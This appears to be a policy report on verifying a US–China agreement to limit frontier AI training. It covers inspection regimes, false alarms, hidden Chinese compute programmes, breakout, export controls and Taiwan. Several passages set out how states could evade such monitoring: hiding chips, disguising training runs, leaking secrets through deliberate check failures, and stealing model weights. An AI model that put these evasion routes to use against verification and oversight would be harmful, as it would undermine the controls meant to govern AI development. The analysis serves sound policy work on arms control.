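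Each difficulty makes the other worse. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more of the economy and more military secrets when the technology is everywhere. A state might tolerate close inspection of a few isolated plants, but it is very unlikely to accept the same inspection of every company that uses AI.

Daley considers large AI data centres harder to monitor than missile silos but easier than fermenters that could make biological weapons. They are big, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, but the same chips may serve both commercial customers and an intelligence agency. Dodge and Hochberg object that inspectors cannot see how people use a finished model. This matters less for Daley's proposed agreement because it covers only very large training runs, which are much rarer than uses of a model and easier to recognise.

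### Daley's three warnings

Daley's first warning, taken from Coe and Vaynman, is that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask about the number of chips, their connections and their network traffic, and could then learn how a leading laboratory organises its work and which sites support national security. Daley wants systems that separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. He considers it unproven that such systems can work against a state. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, which fall far short of a whole inspection system.

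The second warning is that better monitoring can also mean better spying. Even simple reports that a company has obeyed the rules could reveal how often it runs experiments. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data to predict the company's next model. Governments can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already given the same warning about small satellites and AI.

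His third warning, based on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. Scientists can only estimate the chance of missing a secret run. Opponents of the nuclear test ban could reject any agreement on the grounds that a cavity might muffle an explosion. Opponents of an AI deal could do the same with every new way to disguise a training run, and some of their objections would be correct.

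Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can also increase this fear, because it allows monitors to infer more from whatever they receive, so a technical improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

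Better monitoring can also make spying easier, depending on how engineers improve it. If they install more sensors and send the readings abroad, detection and spying both improve. If they instead increase the number of random checks from 300 to 3,000 and release only the verdicts, they are much more likely to catch a small violation without telling the other country much more. However, the secure computers used for the checks would handle ten times as much confidential data, so a flaw in them would do more damage. Senators could still reject the result because they wanted a 99% chance of detection instead of 95%.

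Daley therefore recommends that the two countries test monitoring systems together before they negotiate. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial or separate national exercises. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are already working on pilot systems, though the company develops such equipment and so has an interest in the field.

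### Who would run the inspections

In Daley's case, national laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep the records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Other countries that host chips or cloud services would also have to cooperate.

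The evidence could go directly to both capitals, as the hashes do in Cankaya's design, so that each government could draw its own conclusions without the other's permission. This would reduce the risk of deadlock between them. Daley also suggests a panel with security clearances, trusted by both governments, which would test possible ways to cheat and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Cankaya would use inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, because either government might recruit an inspector as a spy.

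Daley leaves punishment to the governments, under terms they have agreed in advance. Baker and colleagues are wary of monitoring devices that can also switch chips off, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Otherwise, a country that accepted monitoring would give its rival a way to shut down part of that country's economy.

### What happens after an anomaly

A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya distinguishes three cases. If the company cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the test. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the company may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault. If the checking computers disagree with one another, they release no verdict, and investigators have to find out why.

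False alarms could be common. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened three million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise three false alarms a day. Treating each as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all as faults would let a cheating government pass off violations as errors. The two governments would have to test the system to learn its normal error rate and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of error or cheating. They would also need to limit unexplained failures, since each deliberate failure can pass one bit of secret information to the other side.

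Daley's graduated penalties begin with closer inspection and could extend to suspending access to each other's markets. The procedure has to be fast, because discovering a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. An undeclared run as large as the one in the example would pass the threshold in six days and finish before a two-month investigation ended.

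## What a hidden Chinese programme could achieve

Such investigations begin with chips that the monitors already know about. China could also run a hidden programme, developing AI on chips or at sites it has concealed from the United States.

The AI Futures Project has estimated what such a programme could do under Plan A. In Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments find 98.5% of existing chips, and China uses the missing 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the project said the hidden programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

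### What each percentage measures

These figures do not match. If the world has 200 million chips, 1.5% of them is 3 million, six times as many as the hidden programme has. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, explains part of the difference. The 98.5% comes from Alexander's blog post, whereas in the scenario each government becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Separately, investigators in the scenario cannot trace about 1% of the compute that companies have sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners have retired the chips. Half of this turns up later.

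| Share of world compute | What it refers to | Chips, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Existing chips that nobody has located, according to Alexander | 3 million |
| 1% | The most that each government thinks the other could be hiding | 2 million |
| 0.5% | Sales that investigators still cannot trace after a search | 1 million |
| 0.1–1.4% | What China could divert, according to the project's model | 200,000–2.8 million |
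| 0.25% | The hidden programme in the scenario | 500,000 |

Rodriguez and Cox add, in a podcast summary of Plan A, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining chips a government could gather for a secret project. Some missing chips no longer work, and others belong to smugglers' customers whom Beijing can't find either.

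Alexander first applies the 98.5% figure to all existing chips, but later writes that the United States can be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in monitored sites. Suppose China owned 20 million of the world's 200 million chips, roughly its present share. Then 1.5% of China's chips would be 300,000, while 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million, or 15% of everything China owned. If the United States owned the other 180 million and each country hid 1.5% of its own chips, the hidden American programme would have 2.7 million chips, nine times as many as the Chinese one.

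The range in the table comes from the project's modelling of hidden programmes, led by Brendan Halstead. The range covers 80% of the outcomes the project considers likely, assuming that China prepares competently for a year before the deal. The median was about 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. The project's members had different intuitions and still consider the estimate very uncertain. The model counts only what China could divert without giving Washington *unambiguous* evidence of a violation. Washington might have strong suspicions well before it had such evidence, as it did about Sverdlovsk.

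### Why it might take more than a decade

Plan A begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. One reader of *AI 2040* was baffled that a hidden programme would then need until about 2044 to finish one year's work.

The project answers that research depends heavily on compute. About 100 million of the world's 200 million chips would have been doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden programme has. By Parrack's square-root rule, 200 times the compute makes research about 14 times as fast, so a year's work with those chips would take the hidden programme about 14 years. If it started in 2030, it would finish in 2044. The match with the project's date is partly luck, because Parrack estimated his rule for laboratories that differed in compute by a factor of 3.5, and the project used a more detailed model.

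This comparison also makes the hidden programme look slower than it might be, because the 100 million research chips would belong to rival companies that duplicate much of each other's work. The project puts the gap between a hidden programme and the leading laboratories at about thirtyfold, and by the same rule the hidden programme would then need five and a half years. A hidden programme with 1.5 million chips, compared with all 100 million, would need about eight years. A simple calculation can therefore support either "more than a decade" or a date well before 2040.

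The authors have other reasons to expect a slow programme. Under the deal, new chips go to monitored sites, so the hidden stock shrinks, whereas the leaders in an open race would keep adding chips. One participant in the discussion thought that AI chips mostly break after about five years. Even if only 10% failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 174,000 in ten years. The authors also expect monitoring to make it very hard for a hidden programme to use the legal models as researchers without anyone noticing.

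Even if the hidden programme caught up with the legal models, China could run far fewer copies of its model. According to Hamamoto, the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents in the world by 2034, or 120,000 for every chip in the hidden programme. China would therefore need a much better model to gain a decisive advantage.

However, once Plan A halts progress on the legal models in 2035, a hidden programme could overtake them by continuing to improve. The governments need to finish their safety work before it does.

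A member of the project thought there was about a 10% chance that a hidden programme would secretly reach AI that outperforms top experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. The second outcome could include breakout. The 10% estimate assumes that the deal starts early. If the two governments waited until AI was doing most AI research, a hidden programme would have less left to do.

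### What 10,000 chips could train

Even a small fraction of the hidden chips would be powerful in absolute terms. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, and all 500,000 would do so in about six days.

This assumes fairly ordinary efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's advertised speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about five times the speed assumed here. The advertised speed is about half as high for the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use in training, so a programme that could train well with 8-bit arithmetic might need only half as long.

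A training run of 10²⁶ operations is large enough to produce a leading model of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer operations than that in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

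If inspectors located 99.99% of the world's 200 million chips, the remaining 20,000 could still train a model as large as those of 2026 in under five months. No realistic search could therefore guarantee that China was not secretly training one. But a search can keep the hidden programme small compared with legal AI development, and Plan A relies on this.

The scenario's reporting rules roughly fit this arithmetic. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for the chips of every company that has more than about 2,800. That many chips would need almost three years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

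However, the 290 days cover only the final training run for a model of this size, once everything else is ready. Developers also need technical know-how, and chips for experiments, failed runs and producing training data. The calculation doesn't show how much compute a superintelligence would need, which nobody knows.

Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for the same run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in 48 days after one year and in eight days after two. After ten years, a single chip could do it in about 70 minutes. That is hard to believe, so the sixfold rate is a poor guide to the whole length of Plan A. Laboratories also achieved that rate while greatly expanding their research, an expansion that Plan A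 would prevent.

Kaplan's statement said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests that a programme with good algorithms could make substantial progress with few chips. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a hidden programme would have little compute for developing good algorithms of its own.

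### What published research would give away

The best objection to the estimate of more than a decade is that Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so a hidden programme could read about algorithms it lacked the chips to discover.

If the programme could use every published improvement at once, 500,000 chips would let it match what 100 million could do at the start of the deal once algorithms had become 200 times as efficient. With 3 million chips, it would need algorithms only 33 times as efficient.

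| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match with 500,000 chips | Time to match with 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 times | 7.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 13.1 years | 8.6 years |

The smaller programme would need ten years only if the yearly gain from algorithmic progress stayed below about 1.7 times. So if published methods work equally well for everyone, Plan A has to slow algorithmic progress to well below its present rate.

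*AI 2040* proposes to do that mostly through additional compute. Regulators would also favour algorithmic progress that is hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular hardware and methods that work only at great scale. One participant in the discussion of the paper thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on scale or compute. If that is right, a hidden programme would gain much less from published research than the table suggests. But 500,000 H100-equivalents is about six times the current capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, so the programme could still use many methods that need great scale by present standards.

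Plan A also predicted that publication itself would slow research, since companies would have less reason to look for discoveries that they had to give away. Critics replied that being first would still be valuable. Romeo Dean, who led Plan A's work on verification, has since accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. The estimate therefore depends on regulators being able to recognise a dangerous improvement in efficiency and agreeing to ban it. Another participant suggested that the plan's main warning signal should be the amount of compute needed for advanced AI, so that the two governments could change the deal before ordinary hardware was enough.

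A sudden discovery that let AI learn as efficiently as a human brain would be harder to deal with, because the hidden programme would already have plenty of compute. One critic assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, in which case 500,000 chips could do the work of about 200,000 brains. The project replies that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without succeeding, and that such leaps have been rare at low levels of compute. That is a reason to think a leap unlikely in any given year, but Plan A would work only if none happened for about ten years.

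### Cheating first and breaking out later

One critic in the discussion argues that China could secretly build a better AI and then move it onto the legal chips, so a hidden programme would not have to win with its own. The scenario has 60 billion legal chips, and 1% of them would be 600 million, or 1,200 times the hidden programme's stock. China would also have a large robot industry for the AI to direct.

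In this case, cheating would become breakout when China seized the legal chips, and the two stages require different defences. Before the seizure, inspectors and spies might find the hidden programme. Afterwards, everyone would soon know what was happening, and the other states would have to stop China from using the legal chips. Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres is meant for breakout and would not help detect the hidden programme.

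The growth of legal compute also means that by 2034 a small gap in the monitoring of declared chips could matter more than all the chips China had hidden. One participant quotes Plan A's target as "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". In 2029 the remaining 0.1% would be 200,000 chips, fewer than the hidden programme has. Out of 60 billion chips, it would be 60 million, though a cheat might be unable to use all of these together.

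### A halt under MIRI's draft agreement

The same hidden chips would be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 draft, would halt development before AI could automate AI research.

The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are low even by 2025 standards, when training DeepSeek's R1 model had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms make models of a given size more capable. The parties could change the limits later.

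The coalition would locate existing chips, bring them together in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose violations of these restrictions.

An executive council, which would at first include only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. States that refused to join or broke the rules could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their AI development if necessary. MIRI's researchers want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

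The draft's thresholds are too low to enforce by counting chips alone. One H100 performs 10²² operations in about 290 days, and about 80 of them perform 10²⁴, the legal limit for a run, in a year. The coalition could hope to find most groups of thousands of chips, but it could not expect to find every group of 80. If it missed a group of 10,000, those chips could still complete a run 100 times the legal limit in 290 days.

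Under Plan A, other countries would meanwhile have billions of chips running models as good as top human experts, whereas during a halt they would have only the models that existed when it began. A member of the AI Futures Project described how a hidden programme with 100,000 chips might succeed during a halt. In this scenario, negotiations over how to restart AI development have stalled in 2040. Since 2030 the hidden programme has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient, so its chips can do as much as 1 to 10 million could with the methods of 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and could probably build superintelligence a few years after that.

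A halt would make the hidden programme's work harder in some ways. If governments enforced the limits on research, the programme's researchers would have to make their own discoveries instead of reading about other people's. A critic of Plan A points out that even a superintelligence would probably need factories, robots and more chips before it could win a war. In a world without large numbers of advanced robots, other countries would probably notice someone building them.

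The same critic thought that spies would be more than 70% likely to uncover a hidden programme during such a halt. If this meant 70% over ten years, with the same chance every year, a programme that needed 14 years would have a 19% chance of escaping detection, and one that needed three would have a 70% chance. If the chance of detection were instead 5% a year, as the Soviet biological weapons programme might suggest, the 14-year programme would have a 49% chance of escaping. Slower research therefore protects a deal partly by giving investigators more time.

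Some participants wanted to destroy most AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. They thought that if the halt then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. This would protect very well against breakout, but it could make cheating more dangerous by increasing a hidden programme's relative size. If governments destroyed 99% of 200 million legal chips and missed 500,000 hidden ones, the hidden chips would go from 0.25% of the legal stock to 25%.

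The critic replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would probably not want to cheat. Another participant answered that greater fear would only make them agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by secretly going slightly above it. The answer is convincing if the danger grows gradually and a government thinks it can take one more step safely, but much less so if both governments believe the next step could kill everyone.

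### How verification reduces a cheat's lead

A deal can survive some cheating if the cheater cannot get far ahead before others respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that verified agreements could be stable. Other states need only keep the possible lead too small to be worth the risk of an uncontrolled race.

Parrack's rule gives a rough estimate of how much progress a hidden programme could make if it ran for two years before anyone discovered it. With a two-hundredth of the research compute its rivals had before the deal, it would make as much progress as they used to make in about 1.7 months. If weak verification let it hide a tenth, it would make about 7.6 months' worth. The other states could make up the smaller lead much more easily, provided they still had working chips and experienced researchers.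 If the halt had destroyed the chips and dispersed the researchers, even a small lead would have time to grow.

Security features inside the chips would make it harder to gather enough compute for a large run. The paper proposes closely testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 10,000 were compromised, as in the training example, the chance would be over 99.99%. These figures assume that testers always recognise a compromised device.

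But stealing a finished model might require compromising only one device. A hidden programme starting from a stolen copy of the best legal model could skip years of work, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply. Plan A and MIRI's draft therefore both need safeguards for model weights that are as strict as their chip accounting.

A breakout, unlike a hidden programme, would become known to the other states almost at once. The departing state could use all the chips it controlled, which for China in the earlier example might be 20 million instead of 500,000. Better inspection would do little to reduce its lead, which would depend on how quickly the others could restart their own development or disable its chips.

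## Chip export controls, Taiwan and the price of Chinese participation

Keeping a hidden programme small depends on China letting inspectors in, and China will want something in return. Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, since it has spent four years trying to keep its best ones out of China. China might also ask the United States to give up some of its technological lead or change its policy on Taiwan.

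### What the American controls cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China since October 2022. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

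Under the US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

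Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. The same rule scraps most of a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, including its export category for model weights.

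American policy has not moved steadily in one direction. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 that December. In June 2026 the administration issued guidance on chip purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said it mostly clarified existing rules.

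### What they have cost China

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much computing power as China, and export controls are part of the reason. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that the controls have slowed China but think they only postpone the day China has very powerful AI. Scarcity also pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

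The controls might have reduced China's computing power much more if they had worked as intended. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Mahmood (2026) puts China's own production of AI compute at about 4% of America's and says that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled or rented American chips. If so, and if stricter enforcement took away half of China's compute, a nine-to-one American advantage would become eighteen to one.

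On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

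The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it does not show how many chips have reached China. Huang also said that Nvidia often can't identify the final users, since they are not its customers. Nvidia has developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to check the identity and location of chips after their sale, but some customers and countries may not accept it. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* proposes making location checks compulsory and banning all sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities. Location checks would also help compile the chip register that an agreement with China needs, so people who want to ban sales and people who want a treaty both have reason to support them.

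### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

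Beijing could offer to relax these controls in a negotiation, though that would probably be worth less than American chips. The controls could also hinder shared development, because Chinese researchers might need Beijing's permission to bring unpublished methods to a joint laboratory, just as their American colleagues might need Washington's.

### Chips in exchange for inspection

In the simplest bargain, the United States would let China buy more chips, and China would let inspectors into the data centres that used them. China would get computing power it can't yet produce at home. The United States would learn how many chips China had and could check what some of them were doing. Legal sales would also make smuggling less profitable, so more of China's chips would be in data centres open to inspection.

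If Brundage and Werner are right that the controls are losing value, Washington should trade them while they still have some. They favour a narrow, transactional deal on AI safety that each side would verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power, though they do not propose this exchange. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

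Selling chips to China to secure a deal would weaken America's ability to act alone if the deal failed. Parrack estimates that American laboratories could make up for a six-month pause in just under seven months, but this depends on their present advantage in compute. If Chinese laboratories doubled their compute, American ones would be only about 1.3 times as fast as them, instead of 1.9, and would need about 19 months.

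China could also expel the inspectors in a day and keep the chips. The United States could limit this risk by selling in instalments, but only at first, because the delivered chips would accumulate. Suppose it sold the equivalent of 1 million H100s a year, in quarterly deliveries, and stopped as soon as China broke the agreement. China would have received the equivalent of 250,000 H100s after one delivery and 3 million after three years, though some of the older chips would have failed by then. China would face a similar problem, because it could stop the inspections but could not take back what the inspectors had learned.

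Renting chips to China would be safer for Washington than selling them. The chips would stay in data centres outside China, where operators could monitor their use and cut off customers if the deal collapsed. Washington could make monitoring a condition of the licences that the November rule requires. But Beijing would have little reason to open its most secret sites in return for a service that Washington could end at any time.

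It is also unclear how much Beijing wants American chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had received little for the H200 and that China did not even want it. The smuggling and the rentals show that Chinese companies want American chips, even if their government discourages buying them. But Beijing may care more about building up China's chip industry, and it would be especially wary of American chips that reported their location to a foreign government. A better offer might be to relax the controls on chipmaking equipment, which would help China make its own chips, though Washington would find this even harder to reverse.

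### Negotiating from a stronger position

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, would tighten export controls before negotiating. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that a deal on AI development is extremely unlikely while China believes it can overtake the United States. He puts the American lead at six months to a year and wants Washington to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up and should settle soon.

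McGuire bases this on the history of arms control between Washington and Moscow. SALT II, START and New START gave both sides equal limits on the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each one, where the United States was ahead. The INF Treaty favoured the United States, which kept its advantage in missiles launched from ships and aircraft. In McGuire's account, Gorbachev accepted it because he had concluded that his country could not afford to keep competing. McGuire finds no case in which a leading state gave up its overall advantage, or a trailing one accepted limits on a decisive technology before concluding that it had lost.

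This is a useful warning against expecting China to give up its chances in an agreement. But McGuire looks only at agreements that states reached, so his history can't show that a larger lead makes an agreement more likely. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb, for example, did not persuade Stalin to make one.

Mahmood writes in a November column that American policymakers want to extend the lead "by up to two years" before negotiating with China, and the column's subheading turns this into a demand by Washington for a two-year lead. The column names no official or document. Its passage on arms control follows McGuire's article of 24 September almost word for word, so the argument probably comes from him. McGuire has left government and now works at a think tank, and his advice is not American policy. The administration has already started talking to Beijing about AI, so it is evidently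 not waiting for a two-year lead before holding any talks.

A two-year lead might be possible if American discoveries stayed secret. At Parrack's estimated speeds, a nine-month lead would take about 32 months to grow to two years. But the present lead is much smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest, and tighter chip controls would only partly fix that. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation needs access to American models as well as chips.

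An American lead in AI would not remove the need for inspection. Even if the United States had the best AI, a weaker Chinese system that could sometimes disrupt American nuclear command would still be very dangerous. Washington would have to know that China had stopped developing such systems, which would require much the same access as under an equal deal.

China fears permanent inferiority. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling someone in Beijing that nuclear coordination took the superpowers more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report based on the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who regard even American calls to slow AI down as a way to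 contain China. State media are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, but the suspicion is unsurprising when some Americans openly propose to negotiate only after China has lost.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also co-wrote OpenSeek, argue that Washington should instead use American strength to get a mutual deal, by threatening to throttle trade. They think China will reject any deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. A mutual deal answers this main Chinese objection, but a government that gives in to such a threat may look for a way out later.

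If this approach failed, Washington could relax the controls again but could not undo China's response. If Beijing concluded that the United States would never let it catch up, it might build chip factories faster, merge its AI companies into a national champion or take greater risks with safety. Every new Chinese chip factory would make future American controls less effective.

### Monitoring that falls mostly on the United States

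Scher and Thiergart describe a very different bargain in one of the hypothetical futures in their report on verification. An American company, working with the US government, develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody has stolen the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence quickly, and threatens war if they continue. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Inspectors spend little time on China because it has few chips.

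The United States would avoid a possibly nuclear war and keep its chips and its best models. China would get warning of any American attempt to rush to superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic benefits. Under this bargain, the United States would give up less hardware than if it sold chips to China, but it would put more secrets at risk, because Chinese inspectors would be inside the American laboratories, which have the most valuable methods to steal.

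A one-sided arrangement could not last long. Parrack estimates that if American laboratories stopped completely and Chinese ones kept working at their present speed, China would need about 11 to 17 months to close a gap of six to nine months. The United States would have longer if it only slowed down, but it would soon want to inspect China too. China would worry about American chips in other countries, which its inspectors might never see.

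If the arrangement broke down, the United States could send the inspectors home and restart its laboratories immediately. It could also stop sharing models and money, though China would keep any model weights it had received. China's main protection would be the threat of war, but it might not be willing to carry it out over an ambiguous violation, which is also a weakness of deterrence by sabotage.

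### Taiwan

A joint register of chips has to start at the factories, and the most important ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan. China claims the island, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and does not say whether it would defend it. The two governments would have to settle who may count the chips leaving Taiwan's factories despite disagreeing about who should rule the island, and Taiwan's elected government would need to cooperate.

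Taiwan would find it very hard to accept Chinese inspectors inside TSMC. They might learn manufacturing secrets that China's chipmakers badly want, and their presence could look like a first step towards Chinese control. Monitoring the gates, as at Votkinsk, might avoid these problems. Inspectors from countries acceptable to all three governments could record chips as they left TSMC, without entering the production lines.

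Beijing could ask for several concessions connected with Taiwan, some much larger than others. The smallest would be permission for Chinese companies to have more advanced chips made at TSMC. The November rule made this harder. According to Morrison Foerster, chipmakers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data centre chips unless the designer is on an approved list or the chipmaker can show otherwise, and the rule leaves chipmakers fewer ways to do so. Washington could loosen the rule and tighten it again later.

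China might also ask the United States to sell Taiwan fewer weapons or to declare that it opposes Taiwanese independence. Such a concession would be much harder to reverse, because if it encouraged Beijing to seize the island, cancelling the AI agreement would not undo the seizure. China would also then control the factories on which the US lead in computing power depends.

Refusing to negotiate also has risks for Taiwan. Brundage and Werner warn that if the United States pursues AI mainly for military supremacy and political influence abroad, China might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply. If a war stopped TSMC's production, the United States would keep its present advantage for a while because it would still have the chips already in its data centres. But China's own factories could keep making chips, and the advantage would shrink.

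An AI agreement needs TSMC's shipping records and some way to check them, but it doesn't require Washington to change its position on Taiwan's status. The United States would probably do best to keep the island's political future out of the negotiations, though it can't stop Beijing from raising the subject. Taiwan and AI were already on the same agenda when Trump met Xi in May 2026, according to Townhall.

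### When China's consent is worth the price

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman frame these choices around three questions in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026): whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The table summarises Sullivan and Feldman's advice for the four in which superintelligence is possible.

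| Catching up | China | Chips and security | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows | A mutual agreement is plausible but fragile |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, compute and key staff | The United States can more easily slow down alone |
| Easy | Racing | Chip controls buy time, but are nearly useless if China has good alternatives | A deal is hard to enforce, but the greater danger may make it more viable |
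| Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences | Holding back is more attractive, but China could race in secret |

Negotiating from strength makes most sense if catching up is hard and China is racing, because tighter controls can then produce a lasting lead. If catching up is easy, Washington gives up less by selling chips and has more to gain from inspection. If China is not racing, the United States can slow down without making concessions to win China's consent, but it will want to check that China has not started. If AI levels off well short of superintelligence, the United States has little reason to make large concessions for a treaty against superintelligence.

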